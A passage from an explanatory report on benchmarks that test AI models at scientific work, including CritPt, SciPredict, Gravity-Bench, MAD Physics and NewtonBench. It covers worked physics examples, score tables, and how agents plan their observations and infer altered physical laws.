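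Wang and colleagues averaged 30 runs of each task, but with only 60 tasks, the standard error on a score of 25% could still be as much as 5.6 points. They tested no human experts. A fair human baseline would be hard to obtain because each task needs a specialist in its narrow area.

### Answers that a model can't guess

CritPt doesn't use rubrics. More than 50 physicists wrote its 71 original problems, each of which took over 40 hours of expert work on average. They compare the problems to the warm-up exercises a supervisor might give a junior graduate student. They chose unpublished, unusual answers so that a model can't look them up or get them right by guessing a common value such as 1/2 or π.

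The one problem published with its solution concerns quantum error detection. Quantum computers make frequent errors. Engineers can spread the information in two qubits (the quantum version of bits) over four, so that a check reveals many of these errors, and then discard the runs that fail it. The model has to work out how often the remaining runs end in the right state.

Zhu and colleagues also split each problem into smaller ones, called checkpoints. In an easier checkpoint for this problem, the circuit has two gates that each act on a pair of qubits. Each gate suffers an error with probability p, and the 15 possible errors are equally likely. Three of the 15 leave the state unchanged, so each gate does damage with probability 12p/15, or 0.8p. The check always catches the damage if only one gate has caused it. If both have, a third of the combinations escape notice. The probability of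 undetected damage is therefore (0.8p)²/3, which equals 16p²/75. Dividing by the share of runs that pass the check gives the share of those runs that are wrong, and the answer is

F = 1 − (16/75)p² / (1 − (8/5)p + (64/75)p²)

where F is the fidelity, the probability that a run that passed the check is in the right state.

The full problem has five such gates and an extra qubit for the check. Each gate can have any one of 15 errors or none, so there are 16⁵, or about a million, combinations. The answer is again one minus a fraction, but now with fifth powers of p in the numerator and denominator. A model that works out that undetected errors grow with p² but miscounts one group of combinations gets no credit.

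GPT-5 solved the easier checkpoint in all five attempts. It never solved the full problem without tools, but succeeded in four of five attempts when it could run code. With both code and web search, it succeeded in two of five, though five attempts are too few to show that search lowered its performance.

CritPt therefore requires much longer chains of reasoning than most GPQA questions, and it offers no answer options to check against. But the problem's author still specifies the circuit, the quantity to calculate and the kind of errors the gates make. In a laboratory, a physicist would have to measure those errors, and the 15 kinds would probably not be equally common.

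Both tests cover study design in similarly limited ways. A CritPt problem can require a model to design or interpret an experiment, but not to run it. The polymer task names both stages of a two-stage method, and the model has to explain why the method makes sense. A model that can explain a good plan may not be able to come up with one, which is harder.

### CritPt scores before and after the 2026 revision

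When CritPt appeared in September 2025, GPT-5 had the best score, 5.7%, which rose to 12.6% with code and web search. The Decoder reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview later scored 9.1% in an independent test without tools. By late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 35.7% on the original problems, also without tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*.

CritPt v2, a 2026 revision of CritPt, has 70 problems, and models can run code in an isolated environment with no internet access. Seven leading models each solved the same 30 problems in all five attempts, so Artificial Analysis removed those 30 from its main index and kept the other 40. On those 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% in October, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 69%, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61% and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 45%. The three-point gap between Astra and Sol is about one problem, which is too small to show that Astra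 is better at physics.

If Astra also solves the 30 easier problems every time, it would score about 84% on the full set. That is far above Fable's 35.7%, but the two scores come from different models, tools and versions of the problems. All seven models solved at least 30 of the 70 revised problems, and even that minimum of 43% is higher than the newer Fable's score on the original set. Either code helps a great deal or the revision made the problems much easier to get right, for example by correcting wrong answers. Running one model on both versions, with and without code, would show which.

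As with HLE, removing the problems that models solve could also leave a larger share of flawed ones. If four of the 70 problems had wrong answers and all four stayed in, the error rate would rise from 6% in the full set to 10% in the hard subset.

Still, models have made large gains on CritPt. The 2025 CritPt paper said the benchmark might resist new generations of models for a long time, but about a year later seven models could reliably solve two-fifths of its revised problems. Long derivations no longer seem to be the main obstacle for an agent that can run code, at least when a physicist has set out the problem.

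### Predicting the result of an experiment

SciPredict tests judgement about what will probably happen in an experiment, which neither GPQA nor HLE was designed to measure. Experts drew its 405 questions from experimental papers first published after March 31, 2025. Half are in biology, and the rest are split equally between physics and chemistry. The model reads how the scientists set up the experiment and what they measured, then predicts a result. It can't search the web, where it might find the paper.

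One question concerns larvae of the marine worm *Platynereis dumerilii*. Scientists exposed them to several chemicals that protect cells during freezing, either singly or in combination. The model must say which treatment would give the highest survival after thawing if the exposure lasted three minutes. Three options each name a single chemical, and the fourth, which is correct, is that all the individual chemicals do equally well. A reader who knows a lot about these chemicals might well choose one of them, since papers and textbooks tend to dwell on differences.

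About 40% of the questions are multiple-choice, 28% ask for a number and 32% ask for a description. A number counts as correct if it falls within a range set by an expert, and Gemini 3 Pro grades the descriptions using rubrics.

Models scored between 15% and 25%, and human experts working in their own fields scored 20%. All these scores are poor. The multiple-choice questions have three or four options, so if only one is correct, a model that guessed on those and left the rest blank would score 10% to 13%. Gemini 3 Pro's five-point lead over the experts is less than two standard errors, so it may partly be luck. Background notes written by experts raised the models' accuracy by only about three points on average.

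Experts were much better than models at judging when to trust a prediction. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they considered impossible to answer without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they considered most feasible to answer without it. The models were right about 20% of the time, regardless of their feasibility or confidence ratings.

Suppose an expert considers a fifth of the questions feasible and gets 80% of those right, but gets 5% of the others right. The expert's overall accuracy is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5%, or 20%. A laboratory could use the predictions for that fifth and run experiments to answer the rest. A model that is right 20% of the time on every kind of question has the same overall accuracy, but the laboratory has no good reason to rely on any of its predictions.

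HLE removed questions that models answered correctly, which inflated the models' measured overconfidence. Selection is less likely to explain their overconfidence here, because the review that Sehwag and colleagues describe did not remove such questions. The models were also more accurate on questions that human experts rated as feasible, so some results were easier to predict, but the models failed to identify which ones.

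Models with higher HLE scores generally did better on SciPredict, but there were many exceptions. DeepSeek v3 did fairly well despite a very low HLE score, while GPT-5.2 and o3 did worse than expected from their HLE scores. Each SciPredict score has a standard error of about two points, so some of these exceptions are probably noise.

The test will also become outdated quickly, because models released since then have probably trained on some of the 2025 papers. Testing current models fairly would require new questions from papers published after the models' training ended.

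### Why accurate predictions don't choose the experiment

Sehwag and colleagues suggest that researchers could use predictions to decide which experiments to spend time and money on. That works best when the aim is to find something that performs well. A chemist looking for the highest yield can test the conditions with the highest predicted yield first.

Research often aims to find out which explanation is right, and then the most predictable experiment can be the least useful. Suppose the worm larvae keep dying after thawing, and a biologist thinks ice and the protective chemical are equally likely causes. The biologist could freeze some larvae without the chemical, but they would almost certainly die from the ice, whichever explanation is right for the treated ones. A model can confidently predict this result, but it doesn't help the biologist choose between the explanations.

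Another option is to soak the larvae in the chemical and rinse them without freezing. They should die if the chemical is the cause and survive if ice is. Even the best prediction of the result would be right only half the time, but this experiment is the better choice because its expected information gain is one bit, while the first experiment's is zero.

A model could therefore answer SciPredict's questions very well and still recommend the wrong experiment. To choose well, it has to work out what each explanation predicts and look for an experiment where the predictions differ. A result that is hard to predict is not necessarily informative, because survival may vary from batch to batch for reasons unrelated to either explanation.

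SciPredict's questions also describe only experiments that scientists considered worth running and publishing. An agent planning its own work has to think of such experiments and reject many worse ones. A fixed-question test could get somewhat closer to this by describing five possible experiments and asking which to run first. But the model still wouldn't have to think of the experiments itself or use the result of the first to choose the next.

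### The case for fixed questions

Fixed questions have practical advantages. In 2025, one attempt at a CritPt problem by GPT-5 without tools cost about 27 cents, so five attempts at each of 70 problems cost less than $100. Writing the original 71 problems took at least 2,800 hours of expert work, or roughly a year and a half for one person working full time, but the same problems can be used to test every later model. The grading server keeps the correct answers private and accepts only complete sets of responses, at most ten a day from each account, which makes it harder to work out individual answers by trial and error.

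These questions are also easy to repeat. Wang and colleagues ran 60 tasks 30 times each, which produced 1,800 answers per model, far more than they could have asked scientists to grade by hand. SciPredict is cheap because laboratories had already paid for the experiments. Testing a model on 405 experiments that nobody had yet run would cost much more, and many of the answers would take months.

Fixed data also make failures easier to interpret. An agent that reports the wrong mass for a star may have measured badly or reasoned badly, but measurement error can't explain a model's failure on a CritPt problem. The checkpoints narrow down the cause further. GPT-5 solved 15% of them when it had to build on its own earlier answers, and 20% when Zhu and colleagues gave it the correct ones. Earlier mistakes therefore explained some of its failures, but it usually failed the step even when it started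 from correct answers.

These advantages depend on someone having already defined the problem. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks measure reasoning more than the ability to come up with hypotheses, and involve no interaction with the physical world. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which introduces a test of complete physics projects, notes that the FrontierScience research tasks don't grade a model's literature search or write-up. CritPt's hard subset makes up 10% of Artificial Analysis' main index, and the research workflows of Terminal-Bench-Science make up 15%.

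## How can a test make an agent gather its own data within a budget?

In an interactive benchmark, the agent must act in an environment to get the information it needs. An observation budget usually limits how many measurements it may make or their total cost. Gravity-Bench, the source of the two-star investigation described earlier, is one of the simplest tests of this kind. Koblischke and colleagues gave models the same problems both with a budget and with all the data. Comparing the results gives a rough idea of how much worse models do when they have to collect the evidence themselves.

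### Simulated stars and an observation tool

Each simulation follows two stars, usually for ten orbits. The agent gets a question, a Python interpreter and the observation tool. It can request up to ten observations at a time and analyse them before choosing more, up to a total of 100.

Because the tool returns only positions, the agent has to work out everything else. To find one star's mass, for example, it can estimate the other star's acceleration from three positions close together in time and then use

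M = a·d² / G

where a is that acceleration, d is the distance between the stars and G is the gravitational constant. To find the system's total energy, it needs both masses, both speeds and the distance, so a mistake in any of them spoils the answer.

Some of the 16 simulations show ordinary orbits, while in others the stars fly apart or the whole pair drifts through space. Six depart from normal physics. Three of these add a drag force that slows each star at a rate of v/τ and makes the orbit shrink. In the other three, gravity weakens with distance as 1/r^(2+α) instead of 1/r². The agent has to find τ or α, but the question includes the formula.

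Of the 50 tasks, 47 require a numerical answer and three are true-or-false questions, such as whether gravity holds the pair together. Koblischke and colleagues combined each task with several simulations to make 206 task-simulation pairs. These are less independent than 206 separate questions would be, since an agent that overlooks drift can fail many of them for that reason alone.

### How much error is acceptable

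Even an expert can't answer every question precisely from 100 observations, so Koblischke and colleagues set a different error threshold for each task. They wrote an expert solution and ran it on all the data, then on 100 observations at equal intervals. They used the difference, which shows how much accuracy an expert loses without planning the observations, to guide their choice of threshold.

Equal intervals work well for some tasks. With ten observations per orbit, an expert can measure the period accurately, so the error threshold is 5%. A star's maximum speed is harder to measure because a star on an elongated orbit moves fastest only briefly, probably between two observations, so the threshold is 20%. For α, equal intervals gave errors above 1,000%. Koblischke and colleagues set that threshold at 70% and checked that an expert could meet it, which the expert did with 70 carefully planned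 observations and an error under 2%.

The 70% margin is much stricter than it sounds because the question asks only for α, the difference between the exponent and 2. If α is 0.03, the agent has to answer between 0.009 and 0.051. If the question had asked for the whole exponent, 2.03, the same margin would have accepted Newton's value of 2, which an agent can give without observing anything.

An agent could probably pass many of the tasks without planning if it spread its 100 observations evenly and analysed them as well as the experts did.

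### Scores with a budget and with all the data

Koblischke and colleagues list no model on their project website newer than o4-mini-high, which OpenAI released in April 2025. There don't seem to be any published Gravity-Bench scores for models from 2026, so the results below are mainly of historical interest.

| Model | Solved with up to 100 observations | Solved with all the data | Average observations used |
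|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 49.4% | 73.9% | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.5% | 39.5% | 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 16.1% | 34.1% | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 15.5% | 36.1% | 12 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.3% | 26.7% | 13 |

Every model scored 18 to 25 points lower with the budget. The drop was a third of o4-mini-high's full-data score and more than two-thirds of GPT-4o mini's.

The two conditions use the same questions but different thresholds for a correct answer, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of poor planning alone. With all the data, an answer has to be within 5% of the truth on every task. An estimate of maximum speed that is 12% off counts as right with a budget but wrong without one. The gap would be larger if the thresholds were equal.

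The gap may overstate the planning problem because the runs differ in other ways. A hundred observations contain less information than the full table, however well the agent chooses them, and may need a cleverer analysis. The budgeted runs also take more steps, which gives the agent more chances to make a mistake. They cost $81 for o4-mini-high, compared with $16 for the full-data runs. Koblischke and colleagues didn't work out the best observation plan for every task, because that would have taken too much effort, so nobody knows what a perfect planner would score.

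A cleaner comparison keeps the amount of data fixed and changes only who chooses it. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with newer models. Its agents study simulated worlds over a limited number of rounds by choosing where to place test particles and watching how they move. In a second version of the test, a program places the particles at random.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better when they chose the positions themselves than when the positions were random, so both could choose useful experiments. Random placement is easy to beat, though, and this doesn't mean they chose as well as a physicist would. Open-weight models did about equally well either way. Opus kept improving as the limit rose from 2 rounds to 16. GPT-5.5 was ahead with 8 rounds or fewer, but its pass rate didn't improve significantly after 4, so Opus seems to have made better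 use of extra experiments.

### Searching for the closest approach

The elongated orbit mentioned earlier shows most clearly why planning matters. The agent needs to observe the stars near their closest approach, where they spend only 0.2% of the time. The simulation covers a single orbit, so 100 evenly spaced observations are about 1% of the orbit apart. That gap is five times as long as the close approach, so an evenly spaced schedule will miss it about 80% of the time. The experts' evenly spaced schedule did miss it, which led to the 70% error.

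An agent can do better by narrowing the search. It can first spread ten observations across the orbit and find the one with the smallest distance. The closest approach should lie between the two neighbouring observations, which are about 18% of the orbit apart. Ten more observations within that interval narrow it to 3% of the orbit, the next ten to 0.6%, and the next ten to 0.1%, so forty observations are enough.

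In this simulation, the stars also start fairly close together, so the beginning of the orbit looks promising. The experts planned 50 observations, checking both ends of the orbit before concentrating on the later one. The agents typically fixated on the beginning. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet took sparse, evenly spaced observations and reported a distance 93% too large.

There is also a shortcut that needs no observations near the closest approach. Under ordinary gravity, the path of one star relative to the other satisfies

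r = p − ux − vy

where x and y give its position relative to the other star, r is the distance between them, and p, u and v are constants. Three exact observations are enough to find the constants. The closest distance is then p/(1 + e), where e = √(u² + v²).

Suppose an agent sees one star at (−9, 0), (−4, 3) and (−4, −3) relative to the other. The distances are 9, 5 and 5, and solving the three equations gives p = 1.8, u = 0.8 and v = 0. The closest distance is 1.8/(1 + 0.8) = 1, although the agent never saw the stars less than 5 apart.

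This shortcut fails if there is drag or if gravity follows a different law. Where it works, it saves observations, as Kepler's third law does. So a high score on Gravity-Bench may partly reflect knowledge of orbits, which is closer to what GPQA tests. It also means the number of observations an agent uses isn't a reliable measure of how well it planned.

### Two runs that ended with 2% and 45% error

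Koblischke and colleagues also compared two runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to find a star's maximum speed with 40 observations. One run ended with an error of 2% and the other with 45%.

In both runs, the agent estimated speed by dividing the straight-line distance between two positions by the time between them. The star moves along a curve, which is longer than the straight line, so this estimate is too low when the observations are far apart. For a star moving around a circle at constant speed, the estimate is 64% of the true speed when the observations are half an orbit apart, and 90% when they are a quarter of an orbit apart.

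In the successful run, the agent recorded when the star had seemed fastest and took more observations around those times. In the other run, it kept no such record. When it took closer observations in a slow part of the orbit, the estimated speed rose, and the agent apparently inferred that it was approaching the maximum. It then spent more of its budget on the slow part.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet could probably have explained this effect if asked, but in the second run it had to notice the effect in its own data. It didn't, and this affected every later choice. One run is therefore weak evidence of what a model can do, and it makes more sense to average over 206 pairs and three runs, as Koblischke and colleagues did.

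### Stopping early

Gravity-Bench didn't reward agents for using fewer observations, yet even o4-mini-high used only a third of its budget on average. Koblischke and colleagues found that agents tended to stop once they had a plausible answer instead of checking it with more observations, but the researchers couldn't fully explain why. Their prompt gave the observation limit but didn't include an instruction to use the whole budget or check the answer, so a different harness might have produced different behaviour.

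It is hard to say how many points agents lost by stopping early, because the models that used more observations generally scored higher but were also stronger. Some failures were unrelated to the budget. Even with all the data, GPT-4o assumed a star's mass without calculating it in a third of its wrong answers to questions that depended on mass, and in less than a tenth of its right ones. Agents also assumed that the pair's centre of mass was at the origin, or ignored its drift.

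Agents have left budgets unused in other tests. In the *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026), budgets rarely limited the agents, and those with statistical tools seldom ran experiments. *ReplicationBench* (2025) gave agents up to six hours to reproduce results from astrophysics papers. Most runs ended sooner, with the agent either claiming success or reporting a problem it couldn't overcome. The tasks in *Failing to Explore* (2026) included mediocre solutions that were easy to find early, and models often settled for them and made poor use of extra queries.

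Wiemann and colleagues also blame most failures in their simulated worlds on too little experimentation. That explanation seems incomplete, because when they analyzed individual runs, they found that GPT-5.5 mostly failed by not considering the right kind of law.

A larger budget can improve an agent's results without improving its plan. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu and colleagues increased an agent's budget 125-fold, and the share of problems in which it found exactly the right causes rose from 17% to 78%. With the small budget, 90% of its errors concerned variables it had never tested. With the large one, it tested every variable, but 81% of the few remaining errors occurred because it didn't hold the other variables fixed.

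At that benchmark's default budget, a fixed statistical procedure found exactly the right causes in 299 of 300 trials, so the agent had enough money to succeed. When Liu and colleagues limited how much data the agent could buy in a single experiment, its success rate rose from 21% to 64%, apparently because the limit made it use a sensible sample size.

### What Gravity-Bench simplifies

Koblischke and colleagues describe several ways in which their test is easier than real astronomy. There are only two bodies, and the agent always sees their orbit face-on. It can also observe any moment in the past, so if it misses the closest approach, it can go back and look again, whereas an astronomer would have to wait for the next orbit. The agent also knows from the prompt that a suitable set of observations will solve the problem, so it never has to consider whether the problem can be solved.

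The observations are also free of error, which probably makes the analysis much easier. Kristen Menou, one of Gravity-Bench's creators, later worked on *Stargazer* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test with realistic errors and irregular observing times. *Stargazer* gives agents measurements of a star's velocity and asks them to identify the planets pulling on it, so they don't have to collect any data.

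The best of eight models, GPT-5.3-codex, solved 80% of the easy tasks, compared with 95% for a conventional program. No model solved more than 6% of the hard ones. The agents' answers usually fitted the measurements well but often had the wrong planets. Limits on time and tokens cut many of the hard runs short, so the models might have done better with higher limits. But agents can evidently fail on noisy data even when they don't have to collect it, and Gravity-Bench's full-data scores may overstate how well the models would analyze real observations.

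### Deciding when to measure again

Repeating a measurement can be worthwhile only if the measurement is noisy. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) tests whether agents can divide a budget between new measurements and repeats. The agents have 60 measurements, in 15 rounds of four, to search for the best of 160,000 simulated protein variants. Each reading has a typical error of 7.3%. Every measurement uses the same share of the budget, unlike in *MAD Physics*, by Jain and colleagues, where more precise readings use more of the budget.

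Suppose an agent has found two variants with true values of 8.0 and 7.6. If it measures each once, the worse one will look better 31% of the time. If it measures each four times and compares the averages, this falls to 16%. But the six extra measurements use a tenth of the budget, which the agent could have used to look for a variant better than both.

The table shows how five models handled this trade-off on an artificial dataset and on data from a real protein, GB1. In the artificial dataset, the best variant is worth 8.76 and the agent starts with one worth 6.87. The "simple rule" is a short program that tries small changes to its best variant so far and repeats measurements at a fixed rate.

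| Model | Repeats, artificial data | Value of final choice | Repeats, GB1 | Value of final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

On the artificial data, every model chose a worse variant than the simple rule did. The three models that repeated most measurements failed to find good variants. Gemini 3.1 Pro often found a good one but then chose another because of a single lucky reading. On GB1, GPT-6.1 Sol did slightly better than the rule, although the lead is uncertain. Karim and Keon gave the rule an advantage by setting its rate of repeats for each dataset after seeing which rate worked best.

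The models that repeated too many measurements seem to have done so because they failed to generate new variants to try. On GB1, Gemini 2.5 Flash tried an average of only 3.9 different variants in 60 measurements, and DeepSeek V3.1 tried 2.4. When Karim and Keon gave them a list of untried variants, they repeated less and closed most of the gap to the simple rule. A running summary of their own readings made little difference to how often they repeated measurements.

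Gemini 3.1 Pro's problem was harder to fix. When Karim and Keon replayed its runs and used the last round to remeasure its top candidates, they recovered only about a quarter of what it had lost by choosing the wrong candidate. None of the agents could run code, so they had to judge the readings without statistical software. A current agent with a Python interpreter might divide its budget considerably better.

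## Can agents infer an unfamiliar law and trade cost against precision?

Most of the simulated stars in Gravity-Bench obey ordinary gravity, so an agent that knows the textbook formulas can make fewer observations and skip some of the inference. The readings contain no errors and all cost the same. MAD Physics, which Google DeepMind released in May 2026, is harder because many of its systems follow laws that no textbook contains, every reading is noisy, and a precise reading costs more than a rough one.

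### Why test makers alter physical laws

If a simulated world follows real physics, an agent that recognises the situation can write down the law from memory and use its measurements only to fill in a constant. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested how often models could find the right equation from memory alone, using LSR-Transform, an older test that rearranges known equations to solve for a different variable. Given a description of each problem but no data, GPT-4.1 still produced the right equation 35% of the time. When a problem asked for the mass needed to store a given average energy in a driven oscillator, OpenAI's o4-mini recalled the energy formula and solved it for the mass.

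An altered law is a physical law that the test's makers have changed so that a model can't recall it from training. In one NewtonBench task, the force between two masses is

F = C · (m₁m₂)² / r^1.5

where C is a constant and r is the distance. In Newton's law, the product of the masses is not squared and the force falls with r². Told only that the law of gravity had changed, GPT-4.1 guessed m₁m₂/r³. Zheng and colleagues ran the same no-data test on NewtonBench with three models that had scored 35%, 29% and 7% on the rearranged equations. All three scored zero, even with a hint that the law was not the usual one.

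This result means that models can't guess the altered laws, but knowledge of physics can still help them. An agent that knows Newton's law will expect the force to depend on both masses and on some power of the distance, which leaves much less to find out. That seems reasonable to allow, since scientists also start with prior knowledge. Zheng and colleagues considered two alternatives that are hard to recall: obscure real laws, which are too few for a large test, and randomly generated equations, which have little to do with physics.

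### What the agent buys in MAD Physics

Jain and colleagues built three environments: a few balls that attract each other inside a box, a swirling two-dimensional fluid, and two quantum particles in a box. All three follow the measurement equation and budget constraint set out earlier. For each reading, the agent chooses a time, a quantity and a noise level. A less noisy reading uses more of the budget, and the agent must keep its total within that budget.

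Unlike in Gravity-Bench, the agent can only move forward in time, so it can't go back to a moment it missed. After using up its budget, it has to predict the system's state at a time later than any it could have observed.

In the classical environment, one altered law makes the force of gravity F = Gm₁m₂/r, so doubling the distance halves the force instead of quartering it. Another makes a ball harder to push in directions in which it has recently accelerated, and a constant κ sets the strength of this effect.

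In the fluid environment, one alteration adds a sideways force to the standard equations of fluid motion:

f = γ sin(β|u|²) u⊥

Here u is the fluid's velocity, u⊥ is that velocity rotated by 90 degrees, γ is the strength of the force, and β controls how quickly the force varies with speed. Slow fluid drifts to one side and somewhat faster fluid drifts to the other.

In quantum mechanics, the probability of finding particles at given positions is proportional to |Ψ|², where Ψ is the wavefunction. One alteration replaces the exponent 2 with a 1 or a 3. If |Ψ| is twice as large in one place as in another, a particle is normally four times as likely to be there. With an exponent of 1 it is twice as likely, and with an exponent of 3 it is eight times as likely.

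### One precise reading or a hundred rough ones

Suppose a reading with a typical error of σ costs 1/σ² and the budget is 100. A single reading with an error of 0.1 uses the whole budget. The same budget also covers 100 readings with an error of 1 each, and their mean has an error of 1/√100 = 0.1. When the quantity being measured is constant, any equal split of the budget gives the same precision.

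How the agent divides its readings matters a great deal if the quantity changes. Suppose the quantity rises steadily over an hour. A single precise reading gives its value at one moment but doesn't measure the rise. Two readings with an error of 0.14, one at the start and one at the end, cost 50 each and measure the rise with an error of about 0.2. If the agent instead spreads 100 rough readings evenly over the hour and fits a straight line, the error in the rise is about 0.35.

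The two-reading plan is better only if the quantity follows a straight line. If it bulges by two units in the middle of the hour, two readings at the ends can't reveal the bulge, while the 100 rough ones would reveal it fairly clearly. So an agent should take a few precise readings at well-chosen moments if it already knows the form of the law, and otherwise spread many rough readings over the whole period. When a law has been altered, the agent doesn't know its form, at least at first.

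In MAD Physics, a reading with an error of 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 uses 2, 5 or 10 units of the agent's budget, respectively. A hundredfold improvement in precision therefore uses five times as much budget, whereas under the 1/σ² rule it would use 10,000 times as much, so averaging many rough readings makes little sense here. With three balls and a budget of 200, the agent can take six precise snapshots of the whole system, with 20 units left over, or 33 rough ones. The box is 20 units wide, so even a rough reading locates a ball to within about 0.5% of the width. Rough snapshots can be worth taking when the agent needs to see what happened between two precise ones.

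### How four Gemini models did

Jain and colleagues tested four of Google's models in late 2025, each with a Python tool and a fairly small thinking budget of 4,000 tokens. They used two prompts. The Base prompt explains the task and warns the agent not to assume real-world laws. The Strategy prompt also tells it to list rival hypotheses with probabilities, propose two or three measurements, and pick the one with the highest expected information gain per unit of cost.

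The table gives prediction errors, so lower is better. Each "altered" figure is the median over five altered settings. The three environments measure error differently, so only figures for the same environment are comparable.

| Model | Prompt | Classical, ordinary | Classical, altered | Fluid, ordinary | Fluid, altered | Quantum, ordinary | Quantum, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Base | 6.61 | 638 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
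| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Strategy | 48.3 | 464 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Base | 5.97 | 35.4 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Strategy | 7.93 | 26.5 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Base | 1.93 | 13.4 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Strategy | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Base | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
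| Gemini 3 Flash | Strategy | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Stronger models generally made smaller errors, and altered laws raised the error in all but two of the table's 24 comparisons. The Strategy prompt lowered the error in 55 of the 72 combinations of model and setting. It helped Gemini 2.5 Pro most, cutting its typical error under altered classical laws from 13.4 to 0.50. But with both quantum alterations at once, Gemini 3 Flash's error rose from 0.39 to 0.92 with the prompt.

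In every classical setting, including those with ordinary gravity, no model did better than an agent that ignored its data and always guessed the centre of the box. That agent would have an error of about 0.29, if the balls are equally likely to be anywhere in the box. Error is measured in box diagonals, so an error of 13.4 means that the agent placed the balls far outside the box.

The models may still have inferred something. The agent has to predict positions more than 300 seconds after the start, after the balls have crossed the box many times and bounced off its walls. Systems like this are usually chaotic, so a tiny error in a ball's speed can grow until the prediction is useless. We therefore can't tell from the classical scores whether an agent had the wrong law or had the right law with slightly imprecise starting values. The fluid and quantum scores are probably more informative.

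Making an alteration stronger had no consistent effect. When κ doubled from 10 to 20, Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rose from 2.1 to 13.4 with the Base prompt but fell from 1.6 to 0.4 with the Strategy prompt. Each figure comes from only three random starting states, so much of this is probably noise. The pattern is clearer in the quantum results, where changing the exponent from 2 to 1 produced errors of 0.46 to 0.66 for every model, while changing it to 3 left most errors close to normal. The change to 1 also has a larger effect on the bell-shaped wavefunctions at the start. It widens the spread of likely positions by 41%, while the change to 3 narrows it by 18%.

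Jain and colleagues also asked the agents to write down the law they had inferred. The agents got the form right only for gravity that weakens as 1/r. In a simpler version of the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the form of the memory law and only had to estimate κ. Its estimates were accurate when κ was zero and consistently too low otherwise, which Jain and colleagues interpret as a bias towards standard physics. That may be right, but an agent that learned little from its data and always gave a small estimate would produce the same pattern.

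### A run in which the agent rejected the right law

Jain and colleagues publish part of a run by Gemini 2.5 Flash with three balls. The agent sensibly began by assuming ordinary inverse-square gravity. It bought precise readings of all three balls after 0.1 seconds and calculated their accelerations from how far they had moved. The results differed from its predictions by up to 0.27, and it took this as evidence against the law.

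But the balls had barely moved off course in 0.1 seconds. The agent calculated acceleration by doubling the deviation in position and dividing it by the time squared, so a position error of 0.001 became an acceleration error of 2 × 0.001/0.1², or 0.2. Most of the discrepancy was noise. Waiting a full second would have reduced that error to 0.002.

The agent waited one second before its next reading. One ball now seemed to have accelerated 40 times as much as the inverse-square law predicted, so the agent declared that law strongly rejected. But the ball had been heading for the wall at about 1.6 units per second and had bounced. Inverse-square gravity with one bounce puts the ball within a few thousandths of a unit of where the agent saw it. Jain and colleagues label this run as having 1/r gravity, but the published positions of all three balls fit the inverse-square law much better. The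 label is therefore probably wrong, and the agent probably rejected a correct hypothesis.

A rough reading half a second later would have used only 2 units and shown the ball close to the wall. The prompt described the box, and Gemini 2.5 Flash could surely have stated that balls bounce, but it did not account for a bounce when its data looked strange.

### Watching a system and changing it

In MAD Physics, as in Gravity-Bench, the agent can only observe. Jain and colleagues chose this because scientists often can't intervene in what they study or can't afford to. Their quantum environment is a partial exception, since measuring a quantum particle changes its state. There, the agent gets five fresh starts, each with a budget of 30.

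NewtonBench, PhysGym and DiscoverPhysics also let the agent intervene. PhysGym (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) varies how much the agent knows about the problem in advance. In DiscoverPhysics (Wiemann and colleagues), agents place test particles in simulated worlds.

| Test | What the agent controls | Protection against recall | Best score in the original study |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAD Physics | When to look, at what and how precisely | Altered laws | No pass mark, only prediction errors |
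| NewtonBench | The inputs, such as masses and distance | Altered laws | GPT-5, 76% of tasks |
| PhysGym | The values of the variables | Real laws with names and context removed | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 66% with full information and 31% with the least |
| DiscoverPhysics | Position, velocity and charge of test particles | Invented worlds | Claude Opus 4.7, 26% of attempts |

Some questions are much easier when an agent can intervene. To find out how a force depends on mass, an agent in NewtonBench can double one mass and keep everything else fixed. In MAD Physics, the masses never change, so the agent has to compare different balls at different distances and separate the effects of mass and distance. Scores on the two kinds of test therefore aren't comparable, even when the hidden laws are similar.

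### NewtonBench

Zheng and colleagues started with 12 well-known laws, each from a different area of physics, and changed their exponents and operations to produce 108 altered laws. Each altered law appears in three settings, which gives 324 tasks. In the simplest setting, the agent enters values and sees the law's output directly. In the other two, the law is part of a larger system, and the agent has to work back to it using other equations it knows. An answer counts as correct if the formula has the right form, whatever its constants.

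GPT-5 solved 76% of the tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65%, while GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before answering, solved 6%. GPT-5 solved 90% of the easiest tasks but only 40% of the hardest, where Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 17% and every other model less than 6%.

Error-free experiments make the simpler laws surprisingly easy to find. If the force is a product of powers, then

log F = log C + a log m₁ + b log m₂ + c log r

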